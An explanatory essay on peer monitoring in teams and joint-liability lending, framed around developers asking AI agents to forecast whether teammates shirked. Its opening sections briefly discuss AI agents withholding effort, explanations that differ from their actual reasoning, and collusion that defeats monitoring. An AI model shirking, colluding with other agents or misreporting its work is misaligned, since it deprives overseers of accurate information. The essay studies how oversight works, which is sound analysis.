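# Peer monitoring in teams and AI agents that forecast each other's behavior

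## Why can't an overseer tell who shirked from the team's result?

Peer monitoring means that agents of equal rank observe one another's work. It matters most when their overseer, who wants the work done and decides the rewards, sees less of it than they do. Economists have studied it for decades in work teams and among borrowers who are liable for one another's loans. The same problem now arises in software, where developers build systems in which several AI agents (programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks) produce one result together. A developer who wants to know whether each agent did its part can ask the others. For example, each agent can state the probability that its teammate did the work, and the developer can score that forecast once the truth is known.

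The overseer, which economists call the "principal", is the person or system that wants the team to work and sets its rewards. Shirking means putting in less effort or care than the task requires, in a way the overseer cannot directly see. The joint outcome is the team's combined result, such as the success or failure of a project.

### Hidden effort

An overseer who could watch each agent could pay only for the right action. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper to that year's economics prize, describes the more usual case, in which she cannot observe the action and has to tie pay to some imperfect measure of performance. Economists call this moral hazard, or hidden action. The paper adds that even when somebody can observe an action, it may be hard to describe in advance, and a court may be unable to verify it. An action can therefore count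 as hidden even if teammates saw it, when what they saw can't be used to set pay.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) warns against taking "effort" literally and applies the same model to an employee, a lawyer, a doctor and a chief executive. For an AI agent, effort could mean reading the whole file or checking a claim before passing it on. Malenfant (2026) points out in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* that such checks use computing time while the benefit often goes to another agent. Whether AI agents actually hold back is a separate, empirical question.

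*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that AI agents are easier to watch than people. It is a position paper, so it offers arguments rather than measurements. Each agent works from a context window, the limited stretch of text its model can take in at once, and a supervisor does not automatically see what its sub-agent has read there. The supervisor also can't easily work out an agent's behavior from its model's numerical parameters, and the agent's explanation may differ from the reasoning that produced its answer. The paper grants that a developer can collect much of this material, but somebody then has to check it, which takes substantial resources.

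If luck plays no part in the result, an overseer can tell from output whether a single agent shirked. Holmström notes that the overseer can then pay a fixed wage whenever output reaches the level that proper effort would produce, and nothing below it. In a team, a shortfall doesn't show who caused it. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that total output alone makes it difficult to define or determine what each member contributed, and that each member therefore has more reason to shirk than he would working alone or under easy observation. The claim that contributions are difficult to define is the stronger one, because when two people carry a piano upstairs that neither could lift alone, there may be no fact about how much of the carrying each one did. Alchian and Demsetz proposed a manager who monitors the team and holds the firm's equity, which gives him a reason to monitor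 it properly.

### Shares that cannot add up

Ten years later, Holmström (1982) showed that the problem remains even when luck plays no part, and that no way of dividing up the output solves it. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes named after Holmström's article, gives a short derivation and fills the gaps in his proof.

Each agent i chooses an effort aᵢ, which costs it vᵢ(aᵢ). Output x depends on everybody's effort. Since output is all that anyone can observe, agent i's pay can depend only on x; call it sᵢ(x). The agents divide the whole output among themselves, so these payments add up to x. Effort is efficient when a little more of it would add exactly as much to output as it costs the agent who supplies it:

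∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ), for every agent i.

An agent that looks after its own interest weighs the same cost against the part of the extra output that it gets to keep. It stops where

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

Both equations can hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, so agent i must receive the full value of each extra unit of output. The same must be true for every other agent. But if the payments always add up to x, the terms sᵢ′(x) add up to 1, and with two or more agents they cannot all equal 1. In a team of ten with equal shares, each agent bears the full burden of its own effort but receives only a tenth of the output it adds.

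Border labels this a "fake proof" because it covers only pay rules that vary smoothly with output, though rules with sudden jumps do no better. Suppose that everyone in a team of ten works efficiently, and then one agent eases off, saving a dollar's worth of effort. Near the efficient point, output also falls by about a dollar. To deter the agent, the rule must cut its pay by at least a dollar. But nobody can tell from the output which agent eased off, so the rule has to take a dollar from everyone who could have caused the same shortfall. Total pay must then fall by ten dollars when output falls by one, which is impossible if the team always shares out everything it produces.

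An outsider can keep the money that the team forfeits when its output falls short. In Border's version, she sets each agent a bonus larger than the cost of its efficient effort, with the bonuses together totaling less than the value of the efficient output. She pays every bonus if output reaches the efficient level and none if it falls short. An agent who eases off while the rest work therefore loses its whole bonus to save part of a smaller cost. Economists call this arrangement breaking the budget, because the payments no longer add up to the output. Unlike Alchian and Demsetz's manager, the outsider doesn't have to watch the team.

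Bonuses for team success probably work less well in practice than on paper, for several reasons, so even an overseer who cares only about getting the work done may have use for what teammates know about each other. One reason, given by Halac, Kremer and Winter (2021) in *Monitoring Teams*, is that there may be several equilibria, including some in which agents shirk because they expect their teammates to. In their model, each agent has its own task, and the overseer sees only whether a whole group of tasks succeeded. Suppose there are two tasks, and each succeeds with probability 0.8 if its agent works and 0.4 if it shirks. An agent's work then raises the chance of joint success by 0.32 if its teammate works, but by only 0.16 if its teammate shirks. A bonus that just covers the cost of effort in the first case covers half of it in the second, so two agents who expect each other to shirk may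 both do so.

To rule out an outcome where both agents shirk because each expects the other to, the overseer has to pay at least one of them enough to work whatever the other does. Halac and colleagues show that this extra pay grows with the size of the group she judges together, so she gains from judging smaller groups separately whenever she can. In the same model, finer monitoring is worth nothing to her if she accepts that work is only one of several possible equilibria. The value of finer monitoring therefore depends on how far she can rely on agents to expect each other to work.

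Holmström's result also depends on agents being risk-neutral. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that breaking the budget does not generally produce efficient effort when agents are risk-averse. Among balanced-budget rules, the one that works in the widest range of cases is what he calls a "massacre" contract, which punishes all agents but one when the outcome is low. The overseer cannot tell from the outcome whether the spared agent was the one who shirked.

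Measuring output along several dimensions can help. *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper that returns to Holmström's problem, shows that a balanced-budget rule supporting efficient effort generically exists if and only if the number of dimensions exceeds the total number of effort choices divided by one less than the number of agents. A team of two agents with one effort choice each therefore needs at least three dimensions of output, and a single dimension is too few for a team of any size.

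### One failed project, two suspects

Holmström's theorem leaves out luck, so a missed target at least proves that somebody shirked. In most real projects, it could also be due to bad luck. Suppose two agents, A and B, each work with probability 0.9 and otherwise shirk, independently of each other. The project succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work, 0.5 if exactly one works and 0.2 if neither does. The overseer knows these probabilities and learns that the project has failed.

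| What the agents did | Probability beforehand | Chance of failure | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both worked | 81% | 20% | 62.3% |
| Only A shirked | 9% | 50% | 17.3% |
| Only B shirked | 9% | 50% | 17.3% |
| Both shirked | 1% | 80% | 3.1% |

By Bayes' rule, each entry in the last column is the product of the two columns before it, divided by the overall chance of failure, which is 26%. Adding the rows in which A shirked shows that a failure raises the overseer's suspicion of A from 10% to about 20%. Her suspicion of B rises by the same amount. The most likely explanation by far is still that both agents worked and the project failed anyway. After a success, her suspicion of each falls to about 6%.

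Observing more projects would not show the overseer whether A or B shirked. If A shirks every time and B never does, the success rate settles near 50%, well below the 74% she expected, and before long she can be fairly sure that somebody is shirking. But the rate would also settle near 50% if B shirked every time and A never did, and any sequence of successes and failures is equally likely in either case. To tell who shirked, she needs evidence that bears on A and B differently, such as a separate measure of A's part, results from projects A does with someone else, or information from B.

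When luck affects the result, budget-breaking can require bonuses larger than the project's value. Suppose that in the example success is worth 100, failure is worth nothing, and working costs an agent 20. Each agent's work adds 0.3 to the chance of success, or 30 in expected value, which is more than it costs. But if A and B split the proceeds equally, each gains only 15 from its own work, so both shirk. For working to be worthwhile, each needs a bonus of more than 66.7 on success (20 divided by 0.3), or more than 133 in total for a project worth 100. The overseer could offer each agent 70 on success and charge each a fee of 16 in advance. On average, she would then break even and each agent would come out 20 ahead.

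Those figures are averages, and two agents who both worked still lose 36 each on one project in five, counting the fee and the effort. The overseer loses 8 after a success and gains 32 after a failure, so she now does better when the project fails. The third party who breaks the budget may thus become a source of moral hazard herself, a kind of danger that 鵜野 (2024) discusses in *階層組織の失敗*, a Japanese review of Eswaran and Kotwal's 1984 article on the moral hazard of budget-breaking.

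The overseer therefore has reason to look for better information, and in 1979 Holmström and Steven Shavell both arrived at an exact test for it. Under their informativeness principle, an additional signal lets the overseer write a better contract if and only if it carries information about what the agent did beyond what she already has. Holmström's example is insurance against break-ins. If a householder's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much damage it does, the size of the damage adds no information about the precautions, so the householder should pay a fixed deductible and the insurer should cover the damage, whatever its size. A noisy signal can still pass the test. A statement from B about A passes if, among projects with the same outcome, B tends to make it either more or less often when A worked than when A shirked.

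In Holmström's model, the overseer already knows what the agent will do under the contract she has offered, so she has nothing to infer from the outcome. Yet the best contract looks as if she were inferring what the agent did, which Holmström himself calls surprising. In the example, the 10% chance of shirking stands for lapses that the contract has failed to remove, and she is uncertain about those.

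### Asking the teammate

In Holmström's model, team members know no more about each other's effort than the overseer does. In Border's statement of the problem, they can't observe each other's effort and see only the total output. Peer monitoring starts by dropping this assumption. People who share a workshop usually know more than the total output, and AI agents that share files or messages may too.

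A cross-forecast is the probability that an agent states for a teammate's action or contribution. If A's cross-forecast for B is 0.7, A puts the chance that B worked at 70%. A peer report is a statement to the overseer about what a teammate did, such as "B shirked". An agent with incomplete evidence must either say in a peer report that the teammate worked or shirked, or keep silent, but it can express its doubt in a cross-forecast. It can also make a cross-forecast before the teammate has acted.

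A cross-forecast is about B alone, whereas A's forecast of the joint outcome depends on both A's own effort and A's opinion of B, and the overseer cannot separate the two. Suppose A says that the project has a 50% chance of success. In the example, the chance is 50% if only one of them works, so A might have worked and be certain that B shirked, or might have shirked and be certain that B worked.

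To reward a forecast, the overseer needs a formula and, at some point, the truth about B. She might get the truth from an audit, a costly check by which she learns what one agent actually did. Count the truth as 1 if B worked and 0 if B shirked. The quadratic score is then 1 minus the squared error, where the error is the gap between the forecast and the truth. Suppose A privately believes that B worked with probability 0.9, and consider what A can expect from different statements:

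| A states | Score if B worked | Score if B shirked | Average, given A's belief of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The truthful statement comes out best, and this holds for any belief. If A believes p and states q, the expected score works out as

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

A's choice of q affects only the last term, which lowers the expected score unless q equals p. A formula that gives the highest expected score for stating one's true probability is called a proper scoring rule. Many reasonable-looking formulas are not proper. If the overseer paid 1 minus the error, without squaring it, an agent with a belief of 0.9 would expect 0.82 for telling the truth and 0.90 for claiming certainty, so it would do better to exaggerate.

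The guarantee covers only an agent with no other stake in its answer, and even a small outside incentive could outweigh the penalty for misreporting. Rounding 0.9 up to 1.0 lowers A's score by only a hundredth of a point on average. The rule also doesn't give A any knowledge of B. It rewards A for reporting what it believes, even if A has little evidence for that belief.

How much the overseer can learn about B from A's forecast depends on what A could see. If A saw nothing, an honest forecast of 0.9 only repeats the figure she started with. She may also be able to learn about A from the accuracy of its forecasts. An agent that knows only the base rate and always forecasts 0.9 will score 0.91 on average, while one that always sees what B did and forecasts 1 or 0 accordingly will score 1. If A can see B's work only by doing its own, an average score near 0.91 over many forecasts might mean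 that A was shirking, or that B worked where A could not see.

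## What does peer monitoring do in human teams?

Colleagues who see one another's work can act on what they see without involving the overseer. They can help a teammate who is struggling, or stop putting in effort for one who is coasting. Varian (1989), in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, pointed out that the actions economists call unobservable are often just hard for the principal to observe, and that the agents may be well placed to watch each other. His main example was the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh, which lends to small groups whose members are responsible for one another's loans.

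### Peer pressure

Kandel and Lazear (1992), in *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, added colleagues' disapproval to the free-rider problem. In the notation used above for Holmström's model, suppose that N agents share their output x equally. Agent i then chooses its effort aᵢ to maximize

x/N − vᵢ(aᵢ) − P(aᵢ; …).

Here vᵢ is the cost of effort, as before, and P is the peer-pressure function, the loss that agent i suffers from its colleagues' disapproval or its own conscience. The dots stand for whatever else affects the pressure, such as how hard the others work and what they do to watch and sanction each other. The agent stops where

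(1/N) · ∂x/∂aᵢ − ∂P/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

Working harder reduces peer pressure, so ∂P/∂aᵢ is negative, and subtracting it strengthens the agent's incentive to work. In a team of ten with equal shares, each agent receives a tenth of the output it adds, so effort is efficient only if peer pressure makes up for the other nine tenths.

When A and B split the proceeds of their project equally, each was 5 worse off working than shirking, so peer pressure would have to make shirking worse by at least 5 on average. If B notices A's shirking half the time, B's disapproval must be at least as bad for A as losing 10 each time B notices. Sharing the proceeds also gives B a reason to disapprove, since A's shirking lowers B's expected income by 15.

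Kandel and Lazear distinguish guilt from shame. An agent can feel guilty about shirking that nobody saw, but shame requires an observer, so only shame depends on peer monitoring. Peer pressure can make a team work harder and still leave its members worse off, because agents who fall short of their colleagues' expectations suffer from the pressure itself.

### Help that undoes the contract

Colleagues can also make each other's work easier, for example by showing someone how to do a job. Varian asked whether an overseer should prefer a monitor who lowers an agent's cost of working by a dollar or one who raises the agent's cost of shirking by a dollar. The overseer has to offer a contract that the agent will accept and under which the agent prefers working to shirking. Let λ be what the overseer would gain from a small easing of the acceptance condition, and μ the gain from easing the incentive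 condition by the same amount. Raising the cost of shirking eases only the incentive condition, so the overseer gains μ. Lowering the cost of working eases both conditions, because it also makes the job more attractive, so the overseer gains λ + μ. The overseer therefore gains more from help than from the same amount of pressure.

Varian also modeled agents who choose their own teammates or pass on know-how. In a comment on *Monitoring Agents With Other Agents*, Wernerfelt (1990) objected that the overseer in such models can always ignore what agents know about each other, so having several agents can never be worse than having one. He suspected that in large markets, specialists such as credit bureaus and schools would solve the same information problems more efficiently.

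Help with money is riskier for the overseer. Suppose A and B now have separate tasks, each of which succeeds with probability 0.8 if its agent works and 0.5 if it shirks. Work costs an agent 20, and the overseer pays each agent 80 if its own task succeeds. After subtracting the cost of work, an agent expects 44 from working and 40 from shirking, so both work. But because they dislike risk, they agree to pool their bonuses and split them equally. Working now raises an agent's expected pay by 12 instead of 24, which is less than the cost of 20, so both shirk. The overseer loses their effort, and each agent's expected income net of that cost falls from 44 to 40.

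If A and B can see each other work, they can agree to share a bonus only with a teammate who worked. An agent who shirks then loses its insurance and still expects only 40, so both keep working, and the pooling protects them against bad luck. Arnott and Stiglitz (1991), in *Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions*, found the same contrast in insurance when family and friends add to a company's cover without its knowledge. This help displaces market insurance and does harm if family and friends know no more than the company does, but it is beneficial if they can observe each other's effort perfectly.

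In Varian's version of the argument, whether agents help the overseer by insuring each other depends on what they can see about each other's luck. If they insure each other only against differences in results that the overseer also sees, their agreement can only hurt her, because she could have built the same insurance into their pay and chose not to. But teammates may know about misfortunes that don't show in the results, such as an illness in the family. Insuring each other against these makes the job less risky without weakening the link between results and pay, so the overseer can pay them less.

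### The threat of future shirking

Peer pressure in Kandel and Lazear's model works through an agent's feelings about its colleagues. If agents expect to work together again, self-interest may be enough. This table shows what A and B each expect from one project when they split the proceeds equally, after the cost of effort:

| | B works | B shirks |
|---|---|---|
| A works | A 20, B 20 | A 5, B 25 |
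| A shirks | A 25, B 5 | A 10, B 10 |

On a single project, each agent does better by shirking whatever the other does. Now suppose that they expect more projects and can see what the other did. Each works until it sees the other shirk, and from then on it shirks too. By shirking, A gains 5 today but loses 10 on every later project. If A gives the next project a weight δ relative to the current one, the threat keeps A working as long as

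5 ≤ 10 · δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 1/3. The threat is credible because shirking is the best response to a teammate who shirks. The agents still divide the whole output between them, which Holmström showed could not produce efficient effort when pay depends on output alone. They now have something else to lose, because a teammate can respond to their actions directly.

If A and B saw only whether each project succeeded, they could threaten to stop working after a failure. But a failure is weak evidence that the other agent shirked, and δ would have to be at least 0.71 for the threat to deter shirking. Cooperation would also end at the first failure, which would come at the fifth project on average even if neither agent ever shirked. If they see each other's actions, they can ignore failures caused by bad luck.

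Arya, Fellingham and Glover (1997), in *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives*, found a way to make the argument work with only two projects, even though nobody can threaten to shirk after a known last project. In a numerical example from Glover (2012), *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, working costs an agent 1, and a project succeeds with probability 0.8 if both agents work, 0.4 if one does and 0.3 if neither does.

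- In the second round, the overseer pays each agent 2.5 for success, just enough to make working worthwhile if the other works. Both then expect 1. But there is another equilibrium in which both shirk and expect 0.75, because neither would want to work alone.
- In the first round, she pays only 2. An agent could gain 0.2 by shirking while its teammate works. If it does, both play the shirking equilibrium in the second round, and it loses 0.25.

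The overseer's expected bill per agent falls to 3.6, from 4 when she pays 2.5 in both rounds. Halac and colleagues treat a shirking equilibrium as a danger that the overseer must pay to remove, but here she benefits from leaving it in place for the second round.

The agent who carries out the punishment also loses 0.25, so two agents who can settle on the better equilibrium at the start might well return to it after a lapse instead of punishing. Glover acknowledges this objection and replies that people may behave differently once somebody has broken a tacit agreement.

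Seeing each other's actions can also help agents work against the overseer. If the chance of success with one worker is 0.7 instead of 0.4, a second worker adds only 0.1, and agents who work together indefinitely may prefer to take turns, which halves each agent's effort. Glover shows that if they are very patient, the overseer has to raise the bonus from 2 to 5 to stop them from taking turns. Baldenius and Glover (2010), in *Relational Contracts With and Between Agents*, find similar collusion when a manager divides a bonus pool among employees who work together for a long time, and suggest that job rotation might reduce it.

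Even an overseer who can measure each agent's performance separately may want to tie their pay together. *Optimal Incentives for Teams* (Che and Yoo, 2001) studied agents who interact over the long term. As Glover restates its main result, if agents are patient enough, the overseer does best to reward joint performance, because that gives them a reason to keep each other working. The advantage shrinks when luck affects both agents alike, because comparing their results then filters out the luck. In one of Glover's two-round examples, rewarding joint performance costs 15.59 per agent when the correlation in their luck is 0.1, against 18 for rewarding relative performance. When the correlation is 0.3, rewarding joint performance costs 20.82, and the overseer does better to give up on mutual monitoring.

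The field evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Glover cites work by Bushman and colleagues (2012) on top executives, whose results are consistent with less free-riding in teams that have been together longer. The repeated-game argument predicts this pattern, but longer-serving teams may also perform better for other reasons.

### Who can see the cashier?

A study of supermarket cashiers provides more direct evidence that being watched by colleagues matters. In *Peers at Work*, Mas and Moretti (2009) used scanner records from a large American chain to measure how many items each cashier scanned per second. The cashiers' pay depended little on individual output, but customers could choose another line, so a slow cashier made more work for the rest. Shifts overlapped only partly, so a cashier's colleagues changed during the day. Mas and Moretti compared changes in each cashier's speed over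 ten-minute intervals with changes in the usual speed of the colleagues on duty.

In *Peers at Work*, Mas and Moretti found that when colleagues' usual speed was 10% higher, a cashier worked about 1.5% faster (1.7% in their 2006 draft). If cashiers had been free-riding, they would have slowed down when a fast colleague arrived. The draft also cites a laboratory experiment by Falk and Ichino (2006), in which the corresponding figure was 1.4%.

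The increase could have at least two causes. A fast colleague might inspire the cashiers who watch her, or put pressure on the cashiers she can watch. Mas and Moretti could tell these apart because they knew where each register stood and which way it faced. Cashiers sped up when faster colleagues could see them, and did not respond to faster colleagues who couldn't. According to the draft, the arrival of any colleague, fast or slow, sped up the cashiers in her view and slowed down those outside it. Free-riding would explain the slowdown, since an extra cashier leaves less work for the others. The effect was also stronger between cashiers who often worked together and so had more opportunity to reward or punish each other.

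The chain didn't assign shifts at random, so fast cashiers might have arrived just when everyone was about to speed up anyway. Mas and Moretti found no sign of this. The chain set its schedules two weeks ahead, fast cashiers did not tend to arrive just before a rush, and colleagues due to arrive ten minutes later had no effect. It is less clear how far the result extends to other jobs, since cashiers can tell at a glance whether a colleague is working. Slower cashiers accounted for most of the gain, and Mas and Moretti estimated in the draft that a better mix of fast and slow cashiers could save the chain about 124,000 hours of work a year.

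Watching might also backfire if people take it as a sign of distrust. *Should transparency be (in-)transparent?* (Drouvelis, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse, 2021) tested this with 176 students who played 15 rounds in fixed roles. In each round, one player chose high or low effort, and then the other did. They got £8 each if both chose high effort and £2 each if both chose low. If only one chose high effort, that player got nothing and the other got £10. In some sessions, the second player could decide whether to see the first player's choice before choosing, and did so about 80% of the time.

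In half of the conditions, the first player learned after each round whether the second had seen his choice in advance. Players chose high effort 72% of the time in those conditions and 58% in the others, a difference just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (p = 0.056). These figures include sessions in which a computer decided when the second player would see the choice. In sessions where players decided for themselves, the rates were 74% and 62%, with weaker statistical support for a difference (p = 0.125). The experiment therefore provides weak evidence that visible monitoring helps cooperation, and no evidence that it does harm.

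### A bonus for 35,000 people

In February 1995, Continental Airlines promised all 35,000 of its hourly employees a monthly bonus tied to the performance of the whole company. According to Aviation Week's *Continental's on-time employee bonuses reach $3.5 million for November*, each employee would get $65 for any month in which the airline finished in the top three of the government's on-time rankings, and $100 if it came first. In theory, free-riding should have made the scheme useless. If one baggage handler's extra care raised the chance of first place by one in ten thousand, it would earn him one cent on average and the workforce as a whole $350.

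Knez and Simester (2001), in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*, nevertheless found evidence that the bonus raised performance. They compared the change in performance at airports where workers were eligible with the change at airports where they were not (described in the paper's 2000 version). This helps to separate the effect of the bonus from anything that improved the whole airline at the same time. They argue that the bonus worked because Continental organized its employees into autonomous work groups, whose members could monitor each other. The comparison between airports can't by itself establish that mutual monitoring was the reason.

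Management may also have played a part. Forbes, Gil and Zanarone (2025) found in *What Does Governance Do?* that flights sold by a major airline were less delayed when the airline's own employees operated them than when an outsourced regional partner's employees did. They take this as support for the view that firms exist partly to monitor and motivate employees, which both supervisors and peers can do.

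Some of the improvement in on-time rankings may also have been superficial. The government counts a flight as late if it arrives at least 15 minutes behind schedule, so employees can raise the ranking by hurrying a flight that would otherwise arrive 16 minutes late, but not by hurrying one that is already an hour late. *Quality Disclosure and Gaming*, a presentation on airline delays, reports strong evidence of such gaming at airlines whose employees could earn a bonus by meeting a realistic target, but none at airlines without employee bonuses or with targets out of reach. Employees who press each other to earn a bonus have reason to enforce whatever the bonus measures, even if the overseer wants something else.

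### Effort without information

Peer discipline can raise effort without helping the overseer learn who shirked. Suppose that pressure from teammates cuts each agent's chance of shirking in the earlier example from 10% to 1%. More projects now succeed. But when one fails, the overseer's estimate of the chance that A shirked rises from 1% to about 2.4%, and her estimate for B rises by the same amount, so she still can't tell which of them is more likely to have shirked.

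The supermarket chain benefited from cashiers watching each other, but managers did not learn from this who was slow. They could have used the scanner records to find out. According to Mas and Moretti's draft, the chain had never done so, mainly because the computation was too difficult. Similarly, Continental could pay its bonus based on the airline's ranking without knowing which employees had earned it.

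The difference matters most when discipline breaks down. If A shirks and B responds by shirking on every later project, the success rate falls to 20%, and the overseer can eventually infer that both are shirking. B knows that A started it, but the overseer can't tell this from the results. If she replaced B, she would punish the agent who enforced the agreement. To learn what happened, she needs a peer report or a cross-forecast from B, who must have a reason to be honest.

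## What did joint-liability lending show about using neighbors' knowledge?

A bank that lends to villagers without collateral is in the same position as the overseer of a team. It can see whether a borrower repays but not how she used the money, which her neighbors often know. Joint liability for one another's loans, as at the Grameen Bank, gives the neighbors a reason to act on what they know, even if they never tell the bank. A bank can also ask them directly. Researchers have tested both approaches in the field and found that neighbors knew a good deal that joint liability didn't reveal.

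### The neighbor as cosigner

Grameen made loans averaging about seventy dollars to groups of roughly five farmers. Nobody in a group could borrow again until the group had repaid its existing loans. Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, put Grameen's default rate at about 2%, compared with 60 to 70% at some other lenders, and attributed the low rate mostly to peer monitoring.

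In his model, a borrower can put her loan into a safe project or a risky one. The safe project has the higher expected return, but the risky one pays more if it succeeds. The bank can't see which she chose, and if her project fails she has nothing to repay with. Suppose the loan is 100, the bank has to get back 100 on average, and the projects look like this (the numbers are only an illustration):

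| Project | Chance of success | Return if it succeeds | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.8 | 250 | 200 |
| Risky | 0.5 | 330 | 165 |

A bank that expects the borrower to choose the safe project has to charge 125, since it will be repaid only four times in five. The borrower then expects 0.8 × (250 − 125) = 100 from the safe project and 0.5 × (330 − 125) = 102.5 from the risky one. She picks the risky project, which has a lower expected return before repayment but leaves her repaying only half the time, and the bank recovers only 62.5 on average.

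Charging more gives the borrower a stronger incentive to choose the risky project. She pays only if her project succeeds, so adding 10 to the repayment costs her 8 on average with the safe project and 5 with the risky one. A smaller loan helps in Stiglitz's model because the risky project has higher fixed costs, which make it unattractive on a small scale. The bank therefore caps the loan at the largest size for which she still prefers the safe project, even though she would like to borrow more at the same rate.

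Suppose two neighbors, A and B, now cosign for each other. Each agrees to pay 20 if the other defaults and her own project has succeeded. The bank sometimes collects this payment, so it can lower the repayment to 121 and still break even when both choose the safe project. Each borrower then still expects 100. If both choose the risky project, each expects only 99.5, because she now often pays for her neighbor's failure. Two neighbors who decide together will therefore choose the safe project.

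The liability would not be enough if they couldn't see each other's projects. If A secretly switched to the risky project while B stayed with the safe one, A would expect 102.5 and B only 95.2. Cosigning gives B a reason to object, but she can do so only if she knows about the switch.

Stiglitz assumed that neighbors see each other's projects without any effort or expense because they live nearby, and that a cosigner can make a borrower who switches to the risky project switch back. He also assumed that if both chose the risky project, they would agree not to tell the bank. A borrower who broke the agreement could expect her neighbor to report her in return. In his model, the bank gets safer projects without learning who chose which.

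The price is that borrowers carry risk that the bank could bear more easily. In the example, B keeps 129 if both safe projects succeed and 109 if only hers does, whereas without cosigning she would keep 125 either way. Her average income is the same, but it varies more. If U is the value she puts on an income, p her project's chance of success, Y its return, R her own repayment and Q what she owes for her neighbor, her expected utility when both choose the same project is

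p² · U(Y − R) + p(1 − p) · U(Y − R − Q),

counting the utility of a failed project as zero and leaving out the cost of effort.

Stiglitz proved that a small liability leaves borrowers better off despite the added risk. With no liability (Q = 0), a borrower has the same income whether or not her neighbor succeeds, so a tiny difference between the two cases hardly bothers her. But even a tiny liability makes the risky project less attractive, which lets the bank safely lend more. The proof covers only small liabilities, so it doesn't show that neighbors should be liable for each other's full loans.

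He expected peer monitoring to work best in small groups. In a large group, each member bears little of the cost of a default and would rather let somebody else watch the borrowers and incur their ill will. He also expected careful borrowers to team up with each other, leaving the riskiest to form their own groups. Ghatak (1999) studied how neighbors use what they know about each other to choose partners before anyone borrows. A group lender's low default rate could therefore come from monitoring, the choice of partners or the threat of losing future credit, and Grameen's record alone isn't enough to separate these causes.

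### When one default becomes two

In Stiglitz's model, borrowers repay whenever they have the money. In *Group Lending, Repayment Incentives and Social Collateral*, Besley and Coate (1995) treated repayment as a choice and found that joint liability can either raise or lower repayment.

Suppose A and B each owe 100, A has nothing, and the bank will cut off both of them unless it receives the full 200. If future loans are worth 250 to B, she pays both debts, and the bank recovers the 100 it would have lost on a separate loan to A. If future loans are worth only 150 to her, she pays nothing. She would have paid her own 100 to keep borrowing, but paying only her share is no longer enough. The bank then has two defaults instead of one, and it can't tell from its records which borrower couldn't pay and which would have paid her own debt.

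Neighbors can also penalize a defaulter themselves, such as by refusing to help in future. In Besley and Coate's analysis, as *Group Lending Under Dynamic Incentives as a Borrower Discipline Device* (2000) summarizes it, group lending can improve on individual lending if the threat of such penalties is strong enough. *Using Repayment Data to Test Across Models of Joint Liability Lending* offers some support, finding that repayment was better where a defaulter was more likely to lose access to credit throughout the village. But repayment was worse in groups whose members shared more with each other. This may be because close neighbors are too lenient to enforce a loan, or because groups that suffer more bad luck both share more and repay less.

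### Taking the liability away

Xavier Giné and Dean Karlan (2014) tested whether removing joint liability raises defaults, as it should if joint liability is what makes borrowers repay. They ran two randomized trials with a bank in the Philippines. In the first, the bank removed joint liability from some of its 169 existing borrowing centers, chosen at random. In the second, it entered new villages and randomly assigned them joint or individual liability. Groups met weekly in both trials, even without joint liability. Default had not risen in the converted centers after three years, and it did not differ between the two kinds of new village after two years.

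The results are strong evidence against the claim that these borrowers repaid because they were liable for each other, but weaker evidence about peer monitoring. Borrowers who met every week could still see who was falling behind, and a borrower can feel ashamed in front of her neighbors even if they don't have to repay her loan. Friends can also help each other through a bad month without a contract requiring it. Members of the existing centers had chosen each other while they were still liable, so the first trial could not show how people choose partners without that liability. The second trial could have shown this, but the bank formed fewer groups where loans were individual, and it may have avoided places that looked risky.

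Orazio Attanasio and colleagues (2015) compared the two kinds of loan in a trial with 1,148 women in 40 villages in rural Mongolia. They randomly assigned villages to joint-liability loans, individual loans or neither. Repayment did not differ between the two kinds of loan, but access to joint-liability loans increased women's entrepreneurship and their households' food consumption, while individual loans had no significant effect on poverty. Attanasio and colleagues suggest that joint liability may have discouraged women from spending their loans on anything other than investment. That would be close to the effect Stiglitz described, in which neighbors police what a borrower does with the money. The evidence for it is indirect, however, and finding a significant effect for only one kind of loan doesn't establish that the two effects differ.

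Armendariz and Morduch report in *Microfinance Beyond Group Lending* that Grameen and Bolivia's BancoSol both stopped using joint liability for their wealthier and most established borrowers, because group programs tended to limit what those clients could do.

### Asking about the neighbor

Ashok Rai and Tomas Sjöström argued in 2004 that joint liability alone makes poor use of what neighbors know, and that a lender can do better by having borrowers report on each other. A lender has to penalize default, or borrowers who could pay will claim that they can't. But the penalty also hurts borrowers who were merely unlucky, without bringing in any money, and neighbors can often tell these borrowers from the ones who could pay.

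For example, suppose A says that her project failed, and the bank asks B whether this is true. If B confirms it, the bank excuses A. If B says that A is hiding money, the bank gives A a last chance to pay. It rewards B if A pays, and penalizes both of them if she doesn't. A borrower who has the money would rather pay than suffer the penalty, so B gains by exposing a lie and loses by making a false accusation. A therefore has no reason to hide money, and the bank can excuse her when she has none. Under joint liability alone, B would have to pay A's debt or be penalized with her.

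The scheme fails if A can pay B to keep quiet, because A saves far more by hiding her money than B would gain from a modest reward for reporting her. So Rai and Sjöström's case for cross-reports depends on limits to the deals borrowers can make with each other. Stiglitz had assumed that neighbors would keep such a bargain.

### Ranking the neighbors in Amravati

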